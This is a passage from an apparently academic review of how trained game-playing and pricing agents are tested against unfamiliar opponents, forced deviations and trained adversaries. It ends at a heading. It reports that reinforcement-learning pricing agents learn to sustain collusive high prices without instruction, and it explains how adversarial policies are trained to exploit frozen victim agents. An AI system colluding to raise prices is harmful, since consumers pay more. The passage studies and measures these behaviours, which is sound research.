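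The final tests were not entirely new to the entrants, although the bots' code was secret. Teams had received scores on 12 of the 51 tests and had ten days to adjust their agents in response. Trivedi and colleagues also concluded that the final tests were probably more similar to the practice tests than they had expected.

In *Beyond the high score*, Tešić, Zhao and colleagues (2025) later reanalysed the contest results, estimating each entry's abilities from its scores and from labels for the kinds of cooperation each test required. The top entries were more likely to score highly where no cooperation was needed, and some lower-ranked entries seemed better at cooperating. These estimates depend on the labels, which the researchers say need refinement. Still, a high score with strangers is evidence of success in those particular tests, and the tester has to check separately that it came from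 cooperation.

The contest's successor used language-model agents. *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (2025) describes a 2024 competition in which entrants did not know the situation their agents would face or the strategies of the other participants.

Researchers still use the original tests too. Yang, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Partially Observable Zero-shot coordination by Predicting Intention of Partner*, studied agents whose partners are often out of sight. They kept three official bots from Melting Pot's mining game out of training and used them as test partners. Their new method had the highest average score of the methods they compared. They also tested it with twelve held-out partners on four other maps. On one map it scored 249.0, against 165.5 for the next best method. On another it scored 25.4 against 24.0,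 with standard errors of 8.9 and 4.3, so there was no clear difference. A method's advantage over others can evidently depend on the map as well as the partners.

### Unfamiliar opponents that revealed skill

Testing against an unfamiliar opponent can also show that a policy is better than its self-play record suggests. In *OPtions as REsponses*, Vezhnevets, Wu and colleagues (2019) tested their agent, OPRE, on a spatial version of rock-paper-scissors. Two players walk around a grid collecting rocks, papers and scissors, and each sees only a small area around itself. When one tags the other, the game ends, and the payoff depends on what both have collected.

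To make held-out opponents, the researchers trained 14 agents together. They made twelve of them specialists, four each in rock, paper and scissors, by giving a bonus of 10 for each item of the agent's assigned type and a penalty of 5 for any other item. The other two had no assigned type, so the specialists also learned to deal with less predictable play.

OPRE and several standard agents trained separately in self-play. For each design, six agents with different random seeds played one another, and the researchers repeated this five times. One agent's gain is another's loss, so the average payoff within a group is always zero, and self-play scores could not have shown which design had learned the game better.

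The standard agents scored barely above zero against the held-out specialists, while OPRE did much better. It won most of the games that a version trained directly against the specialists would win, but by smaller margins. The margin matters in this game. If the payoff depends on the share of each item a player holds, as in Melting Pot's later version, then the payoff against an opponent with only rocks is proportional to the player's share of paper minus its share of scissors. A player with eight papers, one rock and one scissors gets 0.8 − 0.1 = 0.7, while one with four papers, three rocks and three scissors also wins but gets only 0.4 − 0.3 = 0.1.

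OPRE's design helps explain its success. The network contains 16 simpler policies, called options, and a higher-level part that decides how much weight to give each one. During training, the higher-level part learns to estimate the opponent's situation from OPRE's own observations, and the opponent's observations are used afterwards to correct it. In one recorded game against a rock specialist, a version trained directly against the specialists crossed the grid, looked at the area where the rocks had been, switched to collecting paper and tagged its opponent. When the researchers took an agent trained only in self-play and ran its options one at a time, some collected a particular item, some watched the opponent and one tended to tag it, so the agent already had the parts of a suitable response to a specialist.

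This success did not carry over to Melting Pot 2.0, where Agapiou and colleagues tested OPRE along with other agents and all of them scored close to random in the later versions of the game. Some of those versions have more players, and they suspect that their simple way of feeding OPRE information about several opponents limited its performance. OPRE did play well against the specialists, but that is not good evidence of how the same design would perform in a modified game.

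A second case comes from the game of matching pennies, for which Ostrow, Yang and Seo wrote 503 opponent strategies in eight classes in *Representational Geometry of Social Inference and Generalization in a Competitive Game*. Some strategies repeat a fixed pattern, some copy the agent's choice from a few rounds earlier, and others look for regularities in the agent's play. The researchers trained a network on 310 strategies from three of the classes, switching opponents every 150 rounds without identifying the current opponent in the network's input. The network has a memory of recent rounds, so it can adjust its play to an opponent while its weights stay fixed.

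The other five classes, with 193 strategies, served as unfamiliar opponents. Against them, the network did about as well as networks trained specifically on each class, and came close to the best possible result where that was known. It adapted to opponents with exploitable habits within about 20 rounds. Near-perfect play against one unfamiliar class is not much of an achievement, because the best possible result is to win half the rounds, which an agent can do by choosing at random. Against others, such as those that copy an earlier choice, a perfect player could win every round.

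Ostrow and colleagues also compared the network's internal activity across opponents. For 129 of the 193 strategies, the activity was close to that against some training opponent, which suggests that the network was reusing a response it already had. Another 42 strategies produced activity unlike that for any known strategy or class. Much of the apparent generalisation may therefore consist of recognising familiar behaviour in a new opponent. That is still useful, but it means that a policy can treat an opponent from a new class as a familiar one. Ostrow and colleagues did not test opponents that mix several strategies, which would be harder to match to a single known one.

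### What nobody thinks to script

All these opponents start from someone's idea of what might be worth testing. The fighting-game network beat professionals before anyone tried crouching at the edge. A crouching bot would have been easy to write, but the earlier results gave the researchers no reason to write one. Held-out trained opponents widen the range somewhat, because they learn details of behaviour that no designer specified, but the designer still chooses the general strategy, such as collecting rocks in the case of a rock specialist.

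Writing more scripts helps, but scripts can't cover every way to play a large game. An opponent with ten possible actions has ten billion possible sequences of ten moves, and a script that follows one of them may miss a weakness that a slightly different sequence would expose. Random play can miss weaknesses too. In Gleave and colleagues' experiments, blockers that moved at random almost never beat a simulated runner that a trained blocker usually beat.

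## What does forcing one player to deviate show?

A forced deviation starts from familiar play, unlike a scripted opponent, which often plays strangely from the first move. The tester lets two trained policies settle into their usual pattern, overrides one player's choices for a set time, then returns control to its policy and records what both players do. The tester compares this record with an undisturbed run of the same policies. Economists have used this method on pricing algorithms since at least 2020, and they still disagree about what the results prove.

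### Why price records are not enough

*Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020) describes a simulated market in which two firms sell similar products and set their prices at the same time in every period. Each unit costs 1 to make. If each firm maximises its own profit for a single period given the other's price, each charges about 1.47 and earns 0.223. If they maximise their joint profit, as a monopolist would, each charges about 1.92 and earns 0.338.

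A Q-learning agent sets each firm's price. The agent keeps a table with a row for every situation and a column for every price it can charge. The entry Q(s, p) is its estimate of the total future profit from charging p in situation s, with later profits counting for less. A situation consists of the two prices charged in the previous period. With 15 possible prices, there are 15 × 15 = 225 situations and 3,375 entries. After each period the agent updates the one entry it has just used:

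new Q(s, p) = (1 − α) × old Q(s, p) + α × [profit + δ × max Q(s′, p′)]

s′ is the next situation and max Q(s′, p′) is the highest entry in its row. In the main experiment α, the weight on new information, was 0.15, and δ, the present value of one unit of profit a period later, was 0.95. The agent charged either the price with the highest entry or a random price. At first every price was random, but after a million periods only about 2% were. Training ended once neither agent's preferred price had changed in any situation for 100,000 periods.

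Unlike a neural network, a table doesn't generalise, so an agent's choice in a situation that no longer arises stays as it was when the situation last came up. Random pricing gave each entry about 20 updates on average, so the agents' off-path behaviour should consist mostly of responses left over from earlier in training, with few untrained guesses.

Calvano and colleagues ran 1,000 sessions and measured how far average profit π had risen from the competitive level towards the monopoly level:

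profit gain = (π − 0.223) / (0.338 − 0.223)

The average gain was 85%, although the agents could not communicate and had no instruction to cooperate.

After training, prices stay constant or repeat a short cycle, and neither agent deviates. The price records therefore fit two explanations equally well. Each agent may be keeping its price high because its rival would retaliate against a cut, or undercutting may be profitable and neither agent has discovered this. Calvano and colleagues use "collusion" only for high prices supported by a threat of punishment. They argue that the distinction matters for competition policy because firms would soon drop software that missed an easy profit.

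### What followed a forced price cut

To distinguish the two explanations, Calvano and colleagues forced one agent to cut its price for one period to the level that would earn it the most in that period. Both agents then followed their learned policies. On average, the rival responded by cutting its own price, and both prices then climbed back, in most cases within five to seven periods. The forced cut was unprofitable overall in more than 95% of cases.

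For example, the agents often settled on a price of 1.78, at which each firm earns about 0.32 per period under the experiment's demand formula. If the tester forces firm A down to 1.58, A earns about 0.35 in that period. In the next period, firm B cuts its price by an average of 13%, to about 1.54, and A, now following its own policy again, charges about 1.55. A's profit falls to roughly 0.25, which is 0.07 below its usual level and more than cancels the earlier gain of 0.03. A continues to earn less than usual until prices recover. Calvano and colleagues report an average loss of 3% to 4% over the whole future, with later profits discounted.

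In this market a tester can also read off-path behaviour directly, because a policy lists a price for each of 225 situations. In 92% of sessions, the two policies led back to the usual prices from all 225. In about half of the sessions, each agent's on-path behaviour was a best response to the other's policy. The pairs were very rarely subgame perfect, which would require best responses in all 225 situations.

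### Who is punishing whom?

In *Artificial Collusion*, Den Boer, Meylahn and Schinkel (2022) constructed two policies that produce the same price pattern without being in equilibrium. They simplified the market to two prices, competitive (low) and monopoly (high). A firm that undercuts its rival earns 0.3679 and leaves the rival with 0.1180, so the game is a prisoner's dilemma.

Firms A and B both charge the high price except just after A has undercut B. The table shows what happens when a tester forces one firm to charge the low price in period 1.

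| Period | A forced to cut: prices of A and B | A's profit | B forced to cut: prices of A and B | B's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | high, high | 0.3375 | high, high | 0.3375 |
| 1 | low, high | 0.3679 | high, low | 0.3679 |
| 2 | low, low | 0.2229 | high, high | 0.3375 |
| 3 | high, high | 0.3375 | high, high | 0.3375 |

When A cuts its price, B cuts its price in response, and prices then recover. A gains 0.3679 − 0.3375 = 0.0304 in period 1 and loses 0.3375 − 0.2229 = 0.1146 in period 2, so the cut is unprofitable if δ is above 0.0304 / 0.1146, or about 0.265. When B cuts its price, A does not respond. B could earn 9% more by undercutting A in every period, so the two policies are not in equilibrium.

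B does punish A in this example, so the test on A gives a correct answer about B. It doesn't show whether A punishes B, but a tester can find out by forcing B to deviate too. One-sided punishment is unlikely to explain most of Calvano and colleagues' results. The two agents had the same design, so if punishment had been one-sided in most sessions, forced price cuts would have been profitable in a large share of them.

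Den Boer and colleagues also trained Q-learning agents in the two-price market. Both firms were charging the high price about 75% of the time, although about 57% of runs failed to reach an equilibrium with punishment, the kind that could sustain high prices.

The fall in prices can come entirely from the agent that deviated. In *Algorithmic Collusion Detection*, Courthoud (2021) trained agents that saw only their own previous price and so could not react to a rival. Their prices still ended up closer to the monopoly level than the competitive one. After a forced cut, the rival did not change its price, while the deviating agent lowered its price further before returning to its usual level. The deviating agent's profit rose in the period of the cut and then fell below normal.

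Courthoud attributes this self-punishment to fading exploration. Late in training, an agent almost never tries two random prices in a row. When it tries a lower price once, its own policy then picks an even lower and less profitable one, so it learns a low value for the original cut. It would have to experiment twice in a row to discover that it could keep undercutting. A graph of average market prices after the cut could look like a price war, so testers need to plot each firm's price separately.

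### Price rises and the overshooting argument

A price rise normally benefits the rival, so one would not expect it to trigger a reply that exists to deter undercutting. Epivent and Lambin (2024), in *On algorithmic collusion and reward–punishment schemes*, found that price rises also set off aggressive price wars. Their algorithms sometimes settled on outcomes worse than the competitive one and penalised departures from those too. Epivent and Lambin accept that such behaviour can occur in equilibrium, since players may punish any departure from the expected path. Their finding doesn't rule out punishment, but it makes the reply to a price cut harder to interpret as retaliation for undercutting.

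*Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence* (Lopes de Moraes and De Losso, 2026) confirmed both results on 1,024 trained pairs with learning switched off. After a forced cut, the rival lowered its price in 1,013 pairs, and the usual prices returned in 1,006. Counting pairs also answers den Boer and colleagues' objection that Calvano and colleagues' averages might hide many runs with a different pattern. After a forced rise to the monopoly price, the rival's price fell in 960 pairs, from an average of about 1.78 to 1.51, and then recovered in the same way.

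In 914 of the 1,024 pairs, all 225 situations led back to the same price or cycle. Prices in these pairs would recover after any disturbance, so recovery is weak evidence that the agents are ending a punishment and resuming cooperation.

Calvano and colleagues had anticipated part of this objection. They pointed out that after a small forced cut, both prices fall further before they recover. If one firm is forced to cut its price from 1.78 to 1.74, for example, both firms charge roughly 1.55 in the next period. Calvano and colleagues argue that this overshooting is hard to explain if the system is simply returning to its resting point, but makes sense as punishment.

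Overshooting is evidence against a smooth drift back to the usual prices. However, a price table has separate entries for each situation, so the price can jump between neighbouring situations. The same drop also follows a forced price rise. Overshooting is good evidence that the agents charge low prices in most off-path situations, but it doesn't show that they do so to deter undercutting.

The low replies may instead be left over from early training, when each agent faced a rival that chose prices at random and most off-path situations came up. That would explain why the size and direction of the deviation make so little difference. In Calvano and colleagues' figures, the rival's average reply falls roughly between 1.5 and 1.6 for almost every starting price and every size of cut. Den Boer and colleagues calculate that the most profitable price against a rival that chooses at random is 1.58.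 This explanation is only a conjecture, but researchers could test it with copies of the agents saved during training.

Calvano and colleagues offer other evidence of punishment. When they reduced δ to 0.35, so that future losses mattered much less, the profit gain fell from over 80% to 16%. Agents with no memory of past prices, which cannot punish, also priced close to the competitive level. This is fairly strong evidence that the high prices depend on the agents' memory and on the weight they give to the future.

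They also report a correlation of 0.76 between the harshness of the reply and the profit gain across training settings. This is less convincing because they measure harshness as a percentage price cut. If every reply is a price near 1.55, a higher starting price automatically produces both a larger percentage cut and a larger profit gain.

### Would a better deviation pay?

A forced one-period cut is also a weak test of whether undercutting pays, because the deviating agent immediately returns to its learned policy. In the 1.78 example, A lowered its price again while B's was still high. An agent that could plan its next moves might do much better.

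Calvano and colleagues also forced price cuts lasting five periods and saw a similar pattern. Den Boer and colleagues recommend testing permanent price rises and cuts as well. Longer deviations show whether the rival's response continues, but a tester still has to choose the prices in advance.

Courthoud let an agent search for a profitable deviation instead. He froze one of two trained agents, reset the other's exploration to 100% and let it learn again against the frozen rival. The retrained agent found a more profitable policy, both in Calvano and colleagues' original market and when the agents saw only their own past prices. As a check, he repeated the procedure against a rival that always charged the competitive price, and the retrained agent found no better policy than charging the same price.

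The test that Courthoud proposes for detecting collusion actually detects policies that a rival can exploit. If two agents charged high prices and each was already playing a best response to the other, retraining would find no improvement and the pair would look competitive. The test would also flag an agent that always charged a high price and never punished anyone, although that agent is not colluding in Calvano and colleagues' sense. An improvement after retraining is therefore evidence that the old prices were not in equilibrium, and so that the threat of retaliation was too weak to deter deviation.

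The test would also be difficult to use in a real market, because firms would have to pay for retraining and all their rivals' algorithms would have to stop learning in the meantime. Courthoud tried a cheaper version that retrains an agent on its own past data. In the original market, the retrained agent chose more competitive prices, but its profits were not significantly higher.

In Calvano and colleagues' market, a computer can calculate the best possible deviation exactly, because once the rival's policy is fixed, there are only 225 situations in which to choose a price. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso did this for all 1,024 pairs of agents. The one-period price cut was unprofitable in 92% of pairs, much as in the original study, but the best deviation raised profits by 17.5% on average. In 1,023 pairs, at least one agent could have done better against its partner.

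These results seem to contradict Calvano and colleagues, who found best responses on-path in about half of their sessions and concluded that even a clever opponent could gain very little from the trained agents. The difference may arise because the original study measured one-step losses, as Lopes de Moraes and De Losso describe them. A one-step check changes a single price and assumes that the agent then follows its learned policy. If that policy responds badly off-path, the check will undervalue a deviation that would be profitable with better choices afterwards. The two studies also trained their agents somewhat differently, and Lopes de Moraes and De Losso repeated their tests under the original training rules on only five pairs.

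Lopes de Moraes and De Losso conclude that high prices survive because the agents never try the profitable deviations. That is probably right about the finished policies, but it may understate the effect of the agents' replies to deviations during training. Late in training, agents mostly try one unusual price at a time, and the other agent's reply makes almost all such experiments unprofitable. The replies can therefore help keep prices high between two such learners but fail to do so against a rival that plans ahead.

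The agents' responses also depend on their partner, and agents that keep prices high with the partner they trained with mostly fail to do so with a new one. When Calvano and colleagues paired agents from different sessions and let them go on learning, the profit gain dropped from 85% to about 20% before partly recovering. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso paired strangers with learning switched off, and measured prices instead of profits. Prices were 67% of the way from the competitive level to the monopoly level when agents played their training partners, and 13% when they played strangers.

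In another test, their agents faced a scripted rival that charged a high price until the agent undercut it, then switched permanently to a low one. The agents undercut it anyway, which suggests that they don't recognise threats. However, the test began at the rival's cooperative price, which was off-path for any agent that had settled on a different price, and the agents tend to charge low prices in off-path situations whoever the rival is.

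### Newer algorithms and the dispute in 2026

The criticism so far concerns one simple learning method. In *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing*, Frick (2026) used soft actor-critic, in which neural networks choose prices from a continuous range. He trained 100 pairs of agents for 50,000 periods each, far fewer than Q-learning needs, and the average profit gain was about 30%. He then switched off learning and random variation and forced each agent in turn to make the most profitable one-period price cut.

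Frick reports that learned punishments made 36% of these cuts unprofitable (95% confidence interval 30% to 43%), counting the two agents in each pair separately. When he repeated the unprofitable cuts for five periods, 83% remained unprofitable.

A price cut can be unprofitable even without punishment, though. After 10,000 periods of training, 41% of the cuts were already unprofitable, while prices were still close to the competitive level, where a cut gains little whether or not the rival retaliates. Frick found better evidence of punishment at the end of training. In every run that passed the test, prices were high, the rival cut its price in reply, and both prices then gradually recovered. About 20% of the simulations in which the cut was profitable showed the same pattern, but the punishment was too weak to deter the cut.

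The profitable cuts typically gained only hundredths of a percent. Frick averaged the gain over 100 periods, so a 20% gain in one period that went completely unpunished would appear as only 0.2%. The typical gain is well below that, so in most cases later losses probably offset part of the initial profit.

Frick also plotted how prices moved from every starting point for one representative pair, which had two resting points, one with high prices and one near the competitive level. Prices returned to the high point after small deviations but moved permanently to the low one after larger deviations. That is closer to a real threat than the behaviour of most Q-learning pairs, which return to the same prices after any disturbance. Other pairs had either one or two resting points, so this example doesn't show how common such threats are.

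High prices can also arise without any punishment. Frick mentions that PPO, another popular method, reached profit gains above 80% in about 5,000 periods by charging high prices unconditionally. In Han (2021), *Understanding algorithmic collusion with experience replay*, agents that learned only from periods in which they had not outperformed their rival also reached high prices without punishment. Chica, Guo and Lerman (2025), in *Learning to Charge More*, give mathematical conditions under which high prices persist once the agents stop experimenting.

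Den Boer, Meylahn and Schinkel remain sceptical in the 2026 journal version of *Artificial Collusion*. They conclude that Q-learning reaches collusive equilibria too slowly to matter to a firm, and that the danger from algorithms that learn to collude by themselves "remains to be seen". Frick's results weaken the argument about speed, but 50,000 hourly periods would still take almost six years.

Researchers can identify whole strategies in a game with few enough actions. Kasberger, Martin and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Cooperation*, trained Q-learning agents on the repeated prisoner's dilemma. When the same two agents trained together throughout, those that cooperated often played tit for tat or win-stay-lose-shift, which cooperates only if both players made the same choice in the previous round. Some learned to cooperate only after both players had defected, so two agents following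 this rule cooperate every other round. Hardly any learned grim trigger, which defects in every round after a player's first defection.

When the agents instead trained in larger groups and changed partners between matches, grim trigger became common and the alternating rule disappeared. The game and the learning method were the same in both cases, so whether an agent forgives a defection can depend on which partners it trained with.

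## How can an opponent be trained to find what nobody thought to script?

Scripted opponents and forced deviations test only what someone has thought of trying. Courthoud's retraining test for pricing algorithms avoided that limit by having a learning agent search for a profitable deviation. The same idea works in other games if the tester fixes the weights of the policy under test and trains an opponent solely to beat it. In zero-sum games, the opponent's winnings also have an exact interpretation.

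### Best response and exploitability

Suppose a policy for rock-paper-scissors plays rock 50% of the time, and paper and scissors 25% each. A win is worth 1, a loss −1 and a tie 0. The policy averages zero against a copy of itself, as every policy does in a symmetric zero-sum game. It also averages zero against a player who chooses uniformly at random, since that player wins, loses and ties equally often against anyone. Opponents that always make the same choice get different results.

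| Opponent always plays | Policy wins | Policy loses | Policy's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rock | 25% | 25% | 0 |
| Paper | 25% | 50% | −0.25 |
| Scissors | 50% | 25% | +0.25 |

The best response to a policy is the strategy that does best against it, which here is always playing paper. Mixing choices can't do better, because the result would be an average of the three rows.

Exploitability is how much more a best response wins from a policy than perfect play by that policy would allow. As before, u(π, σ) is the average payoff of policy π against an opponent with policy σ, and v is the value of the game:

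exploitability(π) = v − min_σ u(π, σ)

The rock-heavy policy's exploitability is 0 − (−0.25) = 0.25 per game. An equilibrium policy has an exploitability of 0, and a policy that always plays rock has the maximum, 1. Always playing paper is the best response to the rock-heavy policy, but its exploitability is also 1 because it loses every game to scissors. The best opponent against a particular policy can therefore be much easier to beat than that policy.

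In games where the players have different roles, v is usually unknown. Nobody knows how often a perfect goalkeeper would beat a perfect kicker, for example. A tester can get around this by measuring both players. If u is player 1's payoff, then player 1's exploitability is v − min_σ u(π₁, σ) and player 2's is max_π u(π, π₂) − v. Adding them cancels v:

combined exploitability = max_π u(π, π₂) − min_σ u(π₁, σ)

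### Training against a frozen victim

The policy under test is the victim. Once its weights are fixed, it reacts to each situation according to an unchanging rule, just as the environment does. The opponent can therefore treat the victim as part of the environment. If T gives the probability of moving from state s to state s′ after the victim's action a and the opponent's action b, the opponent faces a new environment with the rule

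T_π(s′ | s, b) = Σₐ π(a | s) × T(s′ | s, a, b)

Only b is left to choose, so the two-player game becomes a single-agent problem, and standard reinforcement learning applies. Against the frozen rock-heavy policy, for example, the opponent's average payoff is 0 for rock, 0.25 for paper and −0.25 for scissors. A learner that tries each move often enough will settle on paper. In self-play, the payoffs would keep changing as the other player learned.

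A random player reaches unfamiliar situations whether or not the victim handles them badly. A trained opponent earns reward when the victim loses, so training makes the moves that led to those losses more likely. But it needs some early successes to learn from, and these may be rare against a strong victim.

A perfect solution to the single-agent problem would be a best response, but training usually finds only an approximation, σ̂. The victim's worst possible result is at least as bad as its result against σ̂, so

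exploitability(π) ≥ v − u(π, σ̂)

The trained opponent's result gives a lower bound on the victim's exploitability. If the opponent wins more than it could against perfect play, the victim's weakness is at least as large as the excess, apart from sampling error. If it doesn't, training may have missed a weakness. For example, if training had stopped at constant rock, the tester would have measured an exploitability of 0 and missed the weakness to paper.

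### Adversarial policies for simulated robots

Gleave and colleagues applied this method to 11 published policies (the victims) in four games between simulated robots. Another research team had trained the victims in pairs by self-play against earlier versions of their opponents, for 680 million to 1,360 million time steps. Gleave and colleagues trained each new opponent for only 20 million steps, which took about eight hours on four processor cores. They trained five opponents per victim from different random starts and reported the best. The new opponents had no access to the victim's weights, and their reward depended only on who won. An opponent trained to beat one particular victim through ordinary moves in the shared environment is called an adversarial policy.

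The clearest result came from You Shall Not Pass, the game in which a blocker tries to stop a runner from crossing a line. The adversarial blocker beat the runner far more often than the normal blocker did. It stayed on the ground in contorted positions, and the runner fell over without any contact.

To check that the adversary's posture caused the falls, Gleave and colleagues blinded the runner to its opponent by replacing the readings of the blocker's position with fixed numbers typical of the start of a game. They left everything else unchanged. Each win rate below comes from 1,000 games.

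| Blocker | Win rate against normal runner | Win rate against blinded runner |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 47% | 78% |
| Adversarial | 86% | at most 1% |

The blinded runner did worse against the normal blocker but won 99% of its games against the adversary. The adversary therefore won only by affecting what the runner saw, not by physically blocking it. The table also shows non-transitivity, because the adversary was the better blocker against the sighted runner but the worse one against the blinded runner.

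The normal runner and blocker can't have been in equilibrium, since a different blocker did much better against the same runner. Their combined exploitability was at least 86 − 47 = 39 percentage points. The result doesn't show how to divide those 39 points between the two, because nobody knows how often a perfect blocker would beat a perfect runner.

Self-play probably missed this strategy because it improves policies in small steps. Two policies trained together can reach a point where no small change helps either one, even though a completely different strategy would. Gleave and colleagues started their opponents from random weights, so the search did not begin near a normal blocker's strategy.

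The method was less successful in sumo wrestling between humanoid robots, where a robot that falls over loses. The adversary learned to kneel in the centre of the ring. One victim fell over in 88% of games while trying to tackle it, but the adversaries won only 62% and 45% of games against the other two victims. Normal opponents had done better against both. In a symmetric game, a 62% win rate still proves that the victim is not an equilibrium policy, but an ordinary tournament would also have shown this.

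The adversaries did poorly in sumo between four-legged Ant robots. Gleave and colleagues suggest that an opponent has more ways to confuse a victim when it controls more of what the victim observes. An Ant's joint positions account for 15 numbers in the victim's observation, while a humanoid's account for 24. But Lan and colleagues' relay test showed that the Ant is also much harder to tip over, so this comparison can't separate the two explanations.

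### Why unfamiliarity alone does not explain the defeats

Random and motionless opponents won less than 1% of games in both kinds of sumo, as they did against the runner. A motionless humanoid presumably collapses too, so the runner could cope with a body on the ground and fell only when that body moved in the ways the adversary had learned.

Gleave and colleagues also compared the victims' internal activations, the numbers that a network's intermediate layers produce as it processes an observation. For one victim in each game, they fitted a statistical model to its activations against a normal opponent, then used the model to measure how unusual its activations were against other opponents. The activations were most unusual against the adversary, but they were almost as unusual against the random player.

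Unfamiliarity alone does not seem to be enough to make a victim lose, since the random player did not win nearly as often as the adversary. In humanoid sumo, even two other normal opponents produced activations about as unusual as the random player's. Unusual activations may be a useful sign that a policy is off-path, but they poorly predict whether it will blunder there.

In penalty shoot-outs, where random and motionless goalkeepers also won often, the adversaries' wins are weaker evidence of a specially triggered mistake.

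Further training partly fixed the runner's weakness. After 20 million more training steps against the adversary alone, the runner lost to it only about 10% of the time, but could no longer play well against the normal blocker. A second version, trained against either the adversary or the normal blocker at random, kept most of its ordinary skill. The normal blocker won 57% of games against this version, about ten percentage points more than against the original runner.

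Gleave and colleagues then froze each corrected runner and trained a new adversary against it. The new adversaries won at least as often as the first one had, and they also beat the original runner. They used a different tactic, lying where the runner would trip over them. The extra training had evidently removed one blunder that an opponent could trigger but left another. Gleave and colleagues find the change of tactics somewhat encouraging, because the new adversaries had to interfere physically with the runner instead of merely confusing it.

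### Local best response in poker

Poker researchers had measured exploitability for years before this work, because the leading poker programs are designed to approximate an equilibrium. A computer can calculate exploitability exactly in two-player limit Texas hold'em, which has about 10¹⁴ decision points. The no-limit version, in which players can bet any amount up to all their chips, has more than 10¹⁶⁰ decision points, which is far too many for an exact calculation.

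Developers built the strongest no-limit poker bots of 2016 by solving a smaller version of the game that treats similar hands as identical and allows only a few bet sizes. During play, the bot has to translate each real situation into its nearest equivalent in the smaller game. This creates a problem similar to the one described so far, although the training method is different. The bot may have a near-perfect strategy for the smaller game and still play the real one badly.

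Lisý and Bowling (2016), in *Equilibrium Approximation Quality of Current No-Limit Poker Bots*, introduced a quick test called local best response. It needs no training, but it does need to know how the bot would act with every possible hand. The test program keeps a probability r(h) for each of the 1,326 pairs of private cards h and updates it after every action a that the bot takes in situation s:

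new r(h) ∝ old r(h) × π(a | s, h)

For example, suppose the bot is equally likely to have a strong or a weak hand, and it raises with 80% of its strong hands and 20% of its weak ones. After it raises, there is an 80% chance that its hand is strong.

The program then picks its own action, on the assumption that no one will bet again afterwards. Folding has a value of 0. If calling costs c chips and the program would win the hand with probability w,

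value of calling = w × pot − (1 − w) × c

A bet or raise can also win at once by making the bot fold. If the bot folds with probability f, and the program wins with probability w′ against the hands that don't fold, then adding b chips on top of the call is worth

f × pot + (1 − f) × [w′ × (pot + b) − (1 − w′) × (c + b)]

Suppose the pot holds 100 chips, calling is free and the program has a 30% chance of winning, so calling is worth 30 chips. If the bot would fold 60% of its hands to a bet of 100, and the program has a 20% chance of beating the rest, betting is worth 60 + 0.4 × (0.2 × 200 − 0.8 × 100) = 44 chips, so the program bets.

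Local best response plays legal poker, so it can't win more on average than a best response, and its average winnings are a lower bound on the bot's exploitability. The bound can be loose because local best response looks only one action ahead. Against a bot that always calls, a best response waits until all the cards are out, then bets everything if it is more likely to win than lose. With stacks of 200 big blinds (a big blind is the larger of the two forced bets that start a hand), it bets on half the hands and wins three quarters of those bets, for an average of 0.5 × (0.75 − 0.25) × 200 = 50 big blinds per hand. Local best response wins only 34 because it bets as soon as it is ahead. When Lisý and Bowling made it wait until the last two betting rounds, it won 49.

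They tested two of the top three bots from the 2016 Annual Computer Poker Competition. All figures below are in thousandths of a big blind per hand. "Late rounds" means the program only checked or called in the first two rounds.

| | Slumbot | Act1 |
|---|---|---|
| Average loss to the leading bots in the tournament | 12 | 17 |
| Loss to test program: pot-sized and all-in bets, late rounds | 4,020 | 2,597 |
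| Loss to test program: 56 bet sizes, late rounds | 3,763 | 3,302 |
| Loss to test program: 56 bet sizes, all rounds | 763 | 2,429 |

A player that folded every hand immediately would lose 750. Both bots lost more than four times that much to their toughest test opponent, although tiny margins separated them from the best bots in the world. The programs in the tournament had similar designs, and none searched for the others' mistakes. Lisý and Bowling did not test the tournament winner, but they expected it to be highly exploitable too.

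These losses overstate the danger from an ordinary rival, who wouldn't know how the bot plays every possible hand. They also can't establish which bot is more exploitable, because each figure is only a lower bound and a better search could change the order. Lisý and Bowling conclude that Act1 was less exploitable than Slumbot, even though Slumbot had beaten it in the tournament. But Act1 lost three times as much as Slumbot when the program used 56 bet sizes in every round.

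Most of the damage to Slumbot and Act1 came from bet sizes that almost certainly exist in their small versions of the game, and Lisý and Bowling attribute most of the losses to the grouping of similar hands. They found the opposite pattern in a bot that distinguished every hand but had prepared for only pot-sized and all-in bets. This bot was close to unbeatable against those bets but very weak against unfamiliar ones. When the opponent used only the familiar bets, an exact best response won just 90 from the bot, and the test program lost 536. With 56 bet sizes, the test program won 2,403.

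A test can miss a weakness that exists. The program looking for one in this bot lost heavily, by 536, although the bot had one even within the restricted game.

### Approximate best response

Local best response estimates the value of each action as if the betting were about to stop, a rule of thumb that suits poker. *Approximate Exploitability* (Timbers, Bard and colleagues, 2022) replaced this rule with a neural network that learns the value of a situation, so that the method works in other games.

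Before each move, their program samples possible states of the game, including hidden cards, according to how likely the victim's earlier actions make them. It simulates many ways the game could continue, using the victim's own policy to predict its replies, and picks a move based on the results. After the game, it trains the network to predict both the moves that came out best in the search and the final result. The improved network then guides later searches.

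This takes far more computing power than the robot experiments did. Each run used about 130 of Google's specialised AI chips.

Timbers and colleagues first tested the method in seven small games where they could calculate exploitability exactly. They made deliberately imperfect approximations of an equilibrium and trained an opponent against each. The opponents recovered between 94.9% and 99.9% of the exact exploitability. This is strong evidence that the method works when the game is small and the victim has substantial weaknesses, but weaker evidence about large games, where the exact value isn't available for comparison.

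Against a reconstruction of Slumbot, the trained opponent won 1,259 thousandths of a big blind per hand. Local best response had won at most 763 from the original Slumbot when it could bet in every round, but as much as 4,020 when it had to wait before betting. The general training method found less than a third of the weakness that local best response, a simple poker program, had already exposed with one well-chosen restriction. All of these figures are valid lower bounds on how much an opponent can win, so for practical purposes the largest is the most informative.

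An opponent's training record shows how long it took to learn an exploit, which its final score does not. In Leduc poker, Timbers and colleagues compared a policy that always folds with a rough approximation of an equilibrium. The two policies had almost identical exact exploitabilities, 1 and 1.01, but the opponent took longer to learn to exploit the second. A weakness that takes a long search to find may be less urgent to fix, at least if attackers have limited access to the victim.

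They also compared two versions of the game-playing program AlphaZero at Go. One won about 77% of their head-to-head games, but it lost to the trained opponent in roughly 40% of games, while the other version lost in only 20%. The program that wins more often can evidently be easier to exploit. But these figures also depend on the search, and the opponent did much better when it first practised on weakened versions of AlphaZero. A similar method later beat a stronger Go program (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2023, *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*).

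### Exact measurements across 7,000 training runs

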